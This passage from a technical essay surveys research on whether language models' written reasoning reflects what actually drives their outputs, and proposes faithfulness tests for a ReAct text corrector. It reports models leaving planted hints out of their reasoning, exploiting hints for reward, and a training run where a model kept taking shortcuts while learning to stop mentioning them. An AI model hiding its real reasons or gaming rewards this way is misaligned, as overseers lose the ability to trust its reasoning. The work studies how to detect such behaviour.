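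Giving the model a list of its edits had a much larger effect. When a program compared the two sentences, extracted each edit and inserted it into the output for the model to explain, coverage rose to 100 for both models. This works only after the correction, because there are no edits to extract before then. Ye and colleagues use the same technique. When Qwen was given the correct sentence, 99.9% of the edits it explained overlapped a real one if a program had extracted them, compared with 49.6% if Qwen had to find them itself.

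The explanation system in *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models* depends on the same step. The researchers first tested GPT-4 on 30 pairs of faulty and corrected German sentences, with one worked example in the prompt. It explained 60.2% of the errors, and about a third of the edits it mentioned were wrong. They then built a pipeline in which one model lists the edits and GPT-4 explains each one. Language teachers judged 93.9% of 1,986 German explanations and 98.0% of 302 Chinese ones correct.

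The 60.2% is the share of errors that GPT-4 explained, and the 93.9% is the share of explanations that were correct, so the difference between them isn't an improvement. For coverage, the better comparison is between 60.2% and the 92.3% of German edits that the listing step found in a separate test.

None of these figures measures process faithfulness. The corrections in the GEE study came from existing collections of learners' writing, so GPT-4 was explaining edits it hadn't made. This is common. For *RE$^2$*, GPT-4o was given the faulty sentence, the correct one, the edits and the error type, and wrote explanations from them. *Explanation based In-Context Demonstrations Retrieval for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) also has a model explain finished sentence pairs, though without a list of edits. In *ArabiGEE* (2026), the model sees each faulty word with its correction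 and chooses from a fixed set of explanations. These explanations can't show an auditor why a corrector made an edit.

When a model explains an edit it has already made, the explanation cannot have caused the edit, but it could still be accurate. The model would need some access to how it had decided, and there is evidence that it may lack this. Barez and colleagues describe a study that traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the sum with other shortcuts. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. A corrector would make the same kind of mistake if it chose a verb form because it was more common, then cited the agreement rule as its reason.

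An explanation written before the edit can at least have contributed to it. The best case for explaining first comes from factual correction. In *RE-EX*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) had models use search results to revise 157 texts written by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 corrected 25.4% of the false facts when it revised directly from the results, and 52.2% when it first explained what was wrong. For GPT-4, the share rose only from 45.2% to 50.2%. A false statement can also count as corrected when the model merely deletes it.

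In factual correction, a builder can also make the explanation necessary to the edit. One model call reads the search results and explains the error. A second call receives the original text and the explanation, but not the search results, so any new figure it adds must come from the explanation or the model's memory. This doesn't work for "combats", because the second call needs to see the sentence, and the sentence alone may be enough to produce the edit.

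A ReAct corrector can write a thought before each edit and later use a list of its edits to write an explanation for the learner. The program should store the thoughts and the explanation separately and label the explanation as written after the edits, so that an auditor doesn't mistake it for a record of how the corrector decided.

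## Testing by changing the reasoning and watching the edit

Suppose a corrector writes that "drugs" is plural and then changes "combats" to "combat". A tester can go back to just before the edit, replace "plural" with "singular" in the thought, and let the corrector continue. If it now leaves "combats" unchanged, the thought influenced the edit. If it still makes the edit, something else was enough to produce it, most likely the sentence itself.

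Most tests of this kind use questions with a short answer, where it is easy to see whether the answer has changed.

### Four ways to tamper with a chain of thought

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced four tests that many later studies build on. They tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model usually wrote three to six sentences of reasoning before each answer.

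| Test | Change to the reasoning | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut it off after each sentence and ask for the answer | Had the model already settled on its answer? |
| Adding mistakes | Put an error into one sentence and let the model continue from there | Does the model use what it wrote? |
| Paraphrasing | Have a model that can't see the question reword it | Does the exact wording carry hidden information? |
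| Filler | Replace all of it with dots | Does extra computation help by itself? |

In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 7.2% of the population. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still contained the correct figure, so the model followed the altered reasoning over the question.

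This happened more often on some tasks than others. In the last two columns below, 0 means tampering never changed the answer and 1 means it always did. The values are averaged over positions in the reasoning.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Early answering | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
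| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied most on its reasoning for problems it did badly on without it. But the gain in accuracy from reasoning is a poor guide to how much the model relied on it. On the logic problems, reasoning improved accuracy by only one point, yet tampering with it changed many answers. Replacing the reasoning with filler didn't improve accuracy on any task, and paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy, so the benefit came from the content of the reasoning.

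Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. In a separate test on addition, models also relied on their reasoning less when the sums were easier. If this applies to text correction, thoughts should matter little for fixing a simple agreement error and more for deciding which of two sources is out of date.

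### Removing or corrupting single steps

Studies from 2026 look at individual sentences of reasoning. In March, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models on up to six tasks. They define *necessity* as the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and *sufficiency* as the share that lead to the same answer when the model receives only that sentence of its reasoning. They combine the two into one score:

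Score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

The table gives results for five of the models. The sentiment task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative.

| Model | Sentiment: necessity (%) | Sentiment: sufficiency (%) | Maths: necessity (%) | Maths: sufficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
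| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models write "decorative" reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes it genuine. They put Kimi's maths results in a category between the two. Kimi solved 2% of the maths problems without reasoning and 96% with it, but removing any one sentence rarely mattered.

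The o4-mini figures are hard to believe. When the model received the review and one sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, whereas random guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match about half the time. Most likely, the program that reads the answers failed to read many of the replies and counted them as changed answers. Basu and Chakraborty found and fixed one fault of this kind, after which Claude's necessity score for sorting news by topic fell from 73% to 3.5%.

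The low necessity scores could also arise because a model has several good reasons for the same answer. Basu and Chakraborty reply that GPT-5.4's score would require at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning, but two are enough. If each supports the answer alone, removing any one sentence leaves at least one line intact, and necessity drops to zero. The model could also still read the review, much as a corrector can still read the faulty sentence.

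Their experiment with conflicting evidence is more useful for text correction. Three models had necessity scores of 3% to 18% on invented reviews with a single clue. The scores rose to between 28% and 35% on reviews with mixed signals, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". A corrector's thoughts may likewise matter more when its sources disagree.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted flawed arguments at the start of the reasoning of 12 open models and let them continue. Across 7,186 problems, they classed 49.7% of the outputs as unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning and the answer didn't match. Contrary to Basu and Chakraborty, they found that reinforcement learning for correct answers can make reasoning less faithful. However, their strict scoring also classes an output as unfaithful when the model spots the planted flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer,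 because the flaw didn't change that answer.

Khanzadeh's *Project Ariadne* (2026) has the same problem. Khanzadeh reversed the first reasoning step of a GPT-4o agent and let it continue. In 23 of 30 traces, the final answer stayed nearly the same. Khanzadeh takes this as proof that the reasoning didn't determine the answer, but also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction and corrected it in a later step. That correction may have restored the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by deleting every step after the corrupted one, so the model can't correct the error in a later written step.

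### Dependence between steps and inside the model

A step can influence an answer without being one of the stated grounds for it. In November, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tried to measure this. A language model first maps which earlier steps logically support each later one. The researchers then limit which earlier steps the tested model can see, and measure how much its predictions change:

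Unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

Here D₂ is the model's dependence on the supporting steps, and D₁ is its additional dependence on other earlier steps. To check the score, the researchers gave Qwen3-30B its own earlier answer to each maths problem, said that an expert agreed with it, and told the model not to mention this. Unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0%. A secret outline of the solution instead raised the whole chain's score from 17.7% to 18.9%. On questions that combine facts from several documents, the outline raised it from 26.0% to 32.8%.

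Inefficiency here means the share of dependence that goes to steps that don't lead to the answer, which was 36% on the maths problems. Deleting those steps and asking for the answer again changed accuracy by at most half a point in eight of ten comparisons. Neither score reliably predicted whether an answer was correct.

The unfaithfulness score has a serious gap for text correction because it measures dependence on earlier steps but not on the question itself. If a corrector based an edit only on the faulty sentence and ignored its thoughts, the score could still be low.

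In September, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, altered the model's internal activity instead of its text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into features that roughly correspond to concepts. They found the features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning, then switched them off:

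Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features off)

In five open models with up to 9 billion parameters, switching off the shared features lowered the probability of the answer far more than switching off the same number of random ones. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect, since high overlap made a large effect only 8% more likely than usual. Some concepts that affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning. The main test used direct answers, so it shows that the two ways of answering share causes but doesn't show that the written reasoning produced the answer.

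### Correcting the model's guesses about errors

The published test closest to text correction involves news summaries that contradict their articles. In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025) use "unfaithful" to describe these factual errors, not a model's reasoning. One model call rates the summary's accuracy from 1 to 5. If the rating is below 5, another call edits the summary, and the cycle repeats for up to five rounds.

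Some versions of the prompt require the model to identify the *span* (the words that contradict the article) or the type of error (such as a wrong person or an invented detail) before each edit. Lee and colleagues then replaced the model's guesses with human labels, making the reasoning more accurate instead of corrupting it.

This comparison used one model, Mixtral 8x7B, on one-sentence summaries. QAFactEval, DAE and FactCC automatically measure how well a summary agrees with its article, and higher scores are better.

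| Information before the edit | QAFactEval | DAE | FactCC | Summaries edited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.55 | 0.870 | 0.136 | 95.2 |
| Guessed span | 2.71 | 0.886 | 0.250 | 92.9 |
| Human-marked span | 2.75 | 0.880 | 0.212 | 94.1 |
| Guessed type | 2.46 | 0.857 | 0.184 | 89.0 |
| Human-marked type | 2.77 | 0.873 | 0.252 | 93.4 |
| Both guessed | 2.55 | 0.858 | 0.281 | 84.4 |
| Human-marked span, guessed type | 2.22 | 0.815 | 0.248 | 77.9 |
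| Guessed span, human-marked type | 2.23 | 0.812 | 0.253 | 76.0 |
| Both human-marked | 2.69 | 0.867 | 0.267 | 89.5 |

Replacing guessed types with human-marked ones improved all three scores. Replacing guessed spans with human-marked ones brought no clear benefit, with one score slightly higher and two lower, even though the guessed spans had an average overlap of only 0.31 out of 1 with the human ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that, for spans, the act of reasoning matters more than getting the span exactly right. If so, a thought could improve an edit even when it points to the wrong words.

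The paper's examples suggest a different explanation. In one summary, Leyton Orient is relegated after losing to Dagenham & Redbridge. The human annotators marked the whole sentence, so an editor can't tell from the label where the error is. Instead of marking a span, the model wrote that the article "mentions that Dagenham & Redbridge won the match" but didn't report Leyton Orient's relegation. Because this is an explanation, it overlaps little with the human label, but that may also be why it helped. If so, the content of the reasoning did matter.

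The repeated rounds could also put human-marked spans at a disadvantage. These spans refer to words in the original summary, which the first edit may remove, while the model can choose a new span each round. An error type is more likely than a marked span to stay relevant after an edit.

The mixed rows also suggest that not all reasoning improves the corrections. Combining one human label with one guess gave lower QAFactEval and DAE scores than no reasoning, possibly because the label and the guess conflicted. The model also edited fewer summaries in those rows, which could partly explain the lower scores.

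In another example, the content of a guess clearly seems to have influenced the edits. A summary described a Russian bill about passports, and the human annotators had marked only the word "parliament" as an error. The model instead picked the clause about passports, rewrote it and added a confusing reference to a "brown threat". In the next round it marked its own addition as the error, and the edits moved further from the original mistake.

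All these figures are averages, and the paper gives no margins of error. Two kinds of reasoning could produce different edits in every summary and still get the same average score. To learn whether a thought influenced a particular edit, a tester has to compare the edits one by one.

### Swapping an agent's thoughts

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, made this kind of comparison with agents that have to archive log files without touching locked ones. Background events change a file's lock without revealing the new setting, so the agent must use the history to work out whether the file is locked. The researchers froze the history just before an action and changed only the thought.

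With no thought, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. The rate fell to 6% with the model's own reasoning, but only to 32% with an accurate table of the locks and 47% with dots of the same length as the reasoning.

They then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. The model never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it used its own reasoning, but it moved the file in 43 of them when given reasoning written for the unlocked version. This test gives stronger evidence than putting placebo thoughts in ReAct's worked examples, because it changes the agent's thought about the decision it is making.

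Altering only the sentences about the lock changed the move in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the plan in its reasoning more than the fact that the plan was based on. Swapping thoughts made little difference to a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, when the lock had changed since the start.

Two other studies found strong effects. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt for one decision with most of the reasoning from another. The model's preferred action matched the transplanted reasoning in 68.9% of 396 pairs. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), an agent playing ALFWorld followed a plausible argument for the wrong action 81.75% of the time, but only 28.25% of the time after training in judging actions. The trained agent's own reasoning still raised its accuracy from 80.75% to 86.5%. An agent that resists a bad thought may therefore be checking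 it against other evidence rather than ignoring its reasoning.

### A protocol for a ReAct corrector

No published study appears to have run such a test on a ReAct text corrector. The nearest work on grammar judges whether an explanation fits its edit, as Ye and colleagues do, without testing whether it caused the edit. But a ReAct trace is well suited to the test because it records each thought just before the action that follows it:

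1. Pick a random sample of edits. For each, save everything the model had in its context just before the edit, including search results and earlier edits.
2. Delete the edit, keep the original thought, and let the model choose its action again. This plain rerun shows how often the edit changes by chance.
3. Return to the same point, alter the thought, and run the model again with the same settings.
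4. Compare the position and wording of each new edit with the original. Count a decision to make no edit as a change, but record unreadable actions separately.

The tester should write down the expected result first. In the Forth Bridge example, the corrector wrote that one search result was about a different bridge and that the other gave 1890. The tester could rewrite this thought so that it treats the wrong bridge as the right one and uses its date, 1964. If the thought controls the edit, the corrector should then write "1964". A change to some other year would suggest that the altered thought merely confused the model.

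Thoughts often include the new wording, as in "the verb should be 'have'", so altering that phrase may only test whether the model copies it. A second version of the test should leave out the conclusion and change only the reason, for example by naming "the Forth Bridge" as the subject instead of "trains". A third should reword the thought without changing its meaning. If rewording the thought changes as many edits as changing the reason does, the model is reacting to any change in the thought, not to the reason in particular.

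The tester must also decide whether the model may write another thought before it acts. Requiring an immediate action isolates the effect of the altered thought. Allowing more thoughts is closer to normal use, but gives the model a chance to recover, as Khanzadeh's agent did.

The protocol is easiest to run on open models. Han and colleagues explain that providers of closed models often block changes to the reasoning. When the researchers put altered reasoning into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as a message from the user.

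In an invented example, a tester runs 300 traces, with one edit from each. After tampering, 84 edits change, or 28%. On a plain rerun, 15 change, or 5%. The difference is 23 percentage points. If the tester treats the two samples as independent, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 / 300 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 300) ≈ 0.056

The margin is about 6 points, so the effect of tampering probably lies between 17 and 29 points. Each trace appears in both samples, so they are paired, and a paired calculation would give a margin of 5 to 6 points, depending on how many edits changed in both runs. If several traces come from the same document, the tester should estimate the margin by resampling whole documents, as Mouseli and Moayedi do with whole episodes.

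The average may hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose 100 of the edits were factual and 200 were grammatical, and tampering changed 60 of the factual edits (60%) and 24 of the grammatical ones (12%). An auditor would then have good reason to read the thoughts behind factual edits, but much less reason to rely on those behind grammatical ones.

### Causes that the thought leaves out

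An edit that changes with the thought may still have causes that the thought doesn't mention. If a corrector wrongly changes "combats" to "combat" after a singular subject, altering its thought might stop the edit. But the model may have written that thought only because "combat" is the more common word. The test only measures whether the thought affects the edit, so it wouldn't detect this cause.

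An unchanged edit is also ambiguous. In "The new drugs combats the infection", the plural subject and the frequency of "combat" might each be enough to produce the edit. Removing the mention of the plural subject from the thought would then leave the edit unchanged, even if the original thought was partly true.

Changing the reasoning can show that a stated reason affects the edit. To find an unstated reason, a tester has to change the input, for example by adding a cue, and check whether the cue appears in the reasoning.

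## Testing by changing the input and reading the reasoning

In the Forth Bridge example, the corrector kept "wants painting" because the phrase is correct British English. Suppose we add a note to the same text saying that the writer isn't a native speaker, and the corrector now changes the phrase to "needs painting" and explains that "wants" is the wrong verb. If this happens reliably, the note influenced the edit, but the explanation doesn't mention it.

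Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test for chains of thought. They planted a *cue* in the prompt, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the right answers, and found that models followed such cues without mentioning them. A tester asks each question with and without the cue, keeps the cases where the answer moved in the cue's direction, and reads the reasoning in those cases. The result is the *disclosure rate*:

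Disclosure rate = changed outputs whose reasoning mentions the cue / all outputs changed by the cue

The tester only has to read the reasoning, not tamper with it, so this test also works on closed models that show their reasoning. The main experiments used questions with short answers, not text correction.

### Hints in exam questions

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice exam questions. DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Reasoning for No Reason*, describes six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. One cited a Stanford professor's opinion, and another told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the models appeared to rely on a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

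In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models and found 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of the rate. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young suggests this difference may be due to more explicit hints, changes to the model, and a judge that used a broader definition of a mention. Disclosure rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare.

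Even within one test, the rate depends on how the reasoning is judged. Young's main judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In his second method, he accepted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Disclosure, Claude as judge (%) | Disclosure, key phrases and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
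| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Hidden data in the question lists this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone took this answer from a restricted database | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The professor hint shows the largest gap. A likely reason is that models often mentioned the professor but argued for the answer on other grounds. A corrector could similarly note that the writer is a learner and then justify the edit with a grammar rule alone. A tester should record separately whether the cue appears in the trace and whether it appears there as a reason for the edit.

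The result also depends on which text the tester checks. Using a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A corrector's thoughts may likewise mention an influence that its explanation to the user omits, which is another reason to store both.

### Sound reasoning that hides a planted answer

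An omission is harder to notice when the rest of the reasoning is sound. In *Correct but Incomplete* (ECIR 2026), Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie gave six small open models 450 questions on school science, arithmetic and general facts, and presented the right answer, rather than a wrong one, as the user's guess. For each model, they sampled 30 cases in which the model's answer had changed from wrong to right.

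One of the researchers read all 180 explanations and found that 173 didn't mention the guess (90% to 100%, depending on the model). Of those 173, 87 still gave a valid argument for the answer (37% to 59%, depending on the model), so an auditor who checked only the logic would have accepted them.

The study probably overstates how often the guess changed the models' judgement. Without the guess, the models scored between 10% and 44% on the yes-or-no questions, below the 50% expected by chance. The scoring program may have marked many answers wrong because it couldn't read them, and the guess may simply have led the models to answer in a readable format. The study also didn't compare the guess with an irrelevant addition to the prompt, which can change answers too. Richards and colleagues say they show only that such explanations exist, not how common they are in normal use.

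### Contradictions without a planted cue

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for hidden influences without adding any to the prompts. For example, they asked models whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and separately whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. Yes can be correct for only one of these questions. They wrote 7,400 such pairs and asked each question 10 times.

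A pair of questions counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest rate, 19.6%, and DeepSeek-R1 had 5.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 16.3% without extended thinking and 3.2% with up to 1,024 tokens of it. With up to 64,000 tokens, the rate rose to about 7%, partly because the model made up reasons for answers it had previously said it didn't know.

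In one pair of questions about the release dates of two films, Claude answered yes to one question in all 25 runs and to the reverse question in 23 of 25. It gave different dates for the same film, each supporting a yes.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that changing the wording of a question may change which facts the model recalls, and those facts may then determine the answer. The reasoning would then be wrong but faithful. They think the bias usually comes first, partly because they could detect some of it in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began. But in 84% of the pairs they checked by hand for Claude without extended thinking, the model reasoned the same way both times and failed to reverse its answer. That looks more like a mistake at the last step than a reason invented to support a bias.

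A tester could adapt this method to a corrector by using two acceptable wordings, such as "different from" and "different to" in British English. If the corrector changes each into the other and cites a rule both times, at least one of the rules must be false. This also tests for over-correction, since neither wording needs an edit.

### Comparing real influences with stated ones

Disclosure tests usually look at one cue at a time, but in *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compared all the main pieces of information in a question. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

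For each piece of information C in a question x, such as the candidates' ages, the researchers estimate two quantities. The *causal effect* (CE) is how much the model's answers change when C changes:

CE(x, C) = average over new values c′ of D_KL( P(answer | x with C = c′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

Here D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The *explanation-implied effect* (EE) is the share of explanations that present C as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across all the pieces of information in the question:

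F(x) = correlation of CE(x, C) and EE(x, C)

A score near 1 means that the model most often cites whatever affects its answers most. A score near 0 means that its stated reasons have little to do with the real influences. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each version of a question. These are the average scores on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 medical exam questions:

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
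|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With so few questions, the ranges of uncertainty overlap heavily, so the ranking of the models may not hold.

One question describes a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asks which of them is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always gave the reasonable answer that it couldn't tell, explaining that the actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, it frequently chose the man who had asked for help. Its explanations never mentioned wealth, which had by far the largest effect on its answers (0.64), and always mentioned what the men were doing, which had almost no effect (0.03). Matton and colleagues think safety training made the model cautious about the topic.

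For a corrector, the pieces of information could be the writer's background, the type of document and the words around the error. Because the score is a correlation, it compares only relative sizes, so a corrector that rarely mentioned any influence could still score well if it mentioned the larger ones slightly more often. An auditor should therefore also look separately at how large each influence is and how often it is mentioned.

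### Whether an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that disclosure tests misclassify incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model that doesn't mention a hint may still accurately report other influences on its answer.

Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses that followed the hint would mention it. For a hint attributed to a professor, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 responses for the small model Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. For hints hidden in the question's formatting or data, extra responses made little difference for any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many omissions come from a lack of space. But Young reports that Chen and colleagues found reasoning was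 longer when it left out the hint, which counts against that explanation. Also, a mention that would have appeared in another run doesn't help an auditor who has only one trace.

Their second argument is stronger. They separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning:

Direct effect = P(hinted answer | hint, original reasoning) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original reasoning)

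Indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original reasoning)

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, so the reasoning helped to produce the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava used an automatic judge that was poor at detecting mentions, but some of their other results held up when they excluded every response containing the hint's words.

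A label about the writer could work in the same way. It might lead the corrector to write that "wants painting" sounds unnatural, and that thought might then cause the edit. The thought would be a real cause rather than a made-up reason, but it would leave out the fact that the corrector would have accepted the phrase from a native speaker.

A planted cue can also change how much the reasoning affects the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that 58% of responses without a cue contained at least one step with a lasting effect on the outcome, compared with 15% with a cue. The cue raised agreement with the suggested answer from 37% to 95%, which left little room for the reasoning to change the answer. A low disclosure rate therefore shows that a model can leave out an influence, but not how faithful its reasoning is when no cue is present.

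### How training changes what models disclose

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model learned to write about shortcuts less but kept taking them. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), wording related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

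This was a small run that wasn't part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept writing about shortcuts roughly as much, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

The same thing could happen to a corrector. Suppose a developer penalizes it during training for giving reasons such as "more formal", hoping to reduce needless edits. The corrector might learn to make the same edits but cite a grammar rule instead. The penalty should apply to the needless edits themselves, which the developer can measure on text that has no errors.

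Rewarding only the final answer doesn't guarantee disclosure either. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found this training improved disclosure modestly at first, then stopped helping. When models learned to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. In 2025, Turpin and colleagues trained models to admit such influences, but Zaman and Srivastava point out that the tests closely resembled the training data. It is unclear whether a corrector trained to disclose one kind of label would disclose another.

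### Whether correcting a typo needs written steps

Omissions matter less if a model can't do the task without writing out its steps, because it then has to write down much of what an overseer needs to see. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asks whether reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR suggests treating the reasoning as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning, rather than as an account of how the model thinks.

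The hints in most disclosure tests need no working out, because the model can copy the suggested answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with cues that do, such as an arithmetic problem. Whether a model needed written steps depended on both the model and the cue. Most models could solve the study's logic puzzles without them, but GPT-OSS-120B needed to write out its reasoning. Models also tended to write out how they used a cue even when they didn't need to, unless they had been told to hide it.

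A capable model can change "recieve" to "receive" without written steps, and correctors trained without rationales fix many grammatical errors. A model doesn't need written steps to notice that a writer is a non-native speaker either. An auditor therefore can't rely on the argument from necessity to show that a corrector will disclose the influence of such a label, although the corrector may do so anyway.

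Some factual corrections may need written steps. To check a total in a financial report, a model may have to add a dozen figures, and an error in the written sum could explain a wrong edit. A developer can test which edits need these steps by running the corrector with its thoughts turned off. If the corrector still makes an edit, the thoughts weren't necessary for it, though they may still have influenced it in the normal run.

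### An author-label test for a corrector

A tester can check a corrector for hidden influences by giving it the same text twice, once with the label "The author is a native speaker of English" and once with "The author is a non-native speaker of English". Everything else, including any search results, should stay the same. The sample should include clear errors, correct sentences, and unusual but acceptable phrases such as "wants painting". Clear errors alone would show little, because the corrector should fix them under either label.

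The label may be a legitimate reason for a different edit, since a native speaker probably meant to write "wants painting", while a learner may have chosen the wrong verb. The test is whether the corrector's explanation includes this reason. A learner who reads "'wants' is incorrect here" learns a false rule. It would be honest and more useful to write "this is correct in British English, but you may have meant 'needs'".

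As with tampering, the tester also needs a plain rerun, this time with the label unchanged. In an invented example, each of 400 sentences contains one phrase that the corrector can edit or leave alone:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Sentences tested | 400 |
| Edits that change with the label | 60 |
| Edits that change on a plain rerun | 12 |
| Changed edits whose trace mentions the label | 9 |

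The simple disclosure rate is:

9 / 60 = 15%

About 12 of the 60 changes would probably have happened anyway, and the corrector can't disclose an influence that wasn't there. Removing them gives:

9 / (60 − 12) = 9 / 48 ≈ 19%

This adjustment assumes that all nine mentions belong to edits that the label really changed. If mentions were equally common among edits that changed by chance, the rate would stay at 15%. The small sample adds more uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for 9 out of 60 runs from about 8% to 26%. Even at 26%, the corrector would usually be leaving out an influence on its edits, so the conclusion would be the same.

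The tester should report the number of changed edits alongside the disclosure rate. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical questions, separately measures how often a hint changes the answer, how often the answer matches the hint, and how often the explanation mentions it. In the invented example, the label changes about 48 of 400 edits beyond chance, or 12%. A corrector with the same disclosure rate but only five such edits would be much less concerning.

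A tester can't tell from a single pair of runs which 48 edits the label changed. Running each sentence ten times under each label would help, though it would take 8,000 runs. If the corrector changes "wants painting" in nine runs out of ten for a non-native writer and one out of ten for a native writer, the label very likely caused the difference. The tester can then read those traces closely. Adding a third label with irrelevant information, such as a document number, would show whether any extra line in the prompt has the same effect.

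## Checking that thoughts, stated edits and executed edits agree

Tampering with thoughts and planting cues both require running the corrector again. A check that takes less compute is to see whether the parts of the existing trace agree with each other.

The check tests whether the stated decision follows from the reasoning and whether the action matches the stated decision. Suppose a corrector writes that "trains" is plural and that a plural subject takes "have". If it then decides to keep "has", its decision doesn't follow from its reasoning. If it decides on "have" but sends the program an edit with "had", its action doesn't match its decision.

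### Both links in simulated poker

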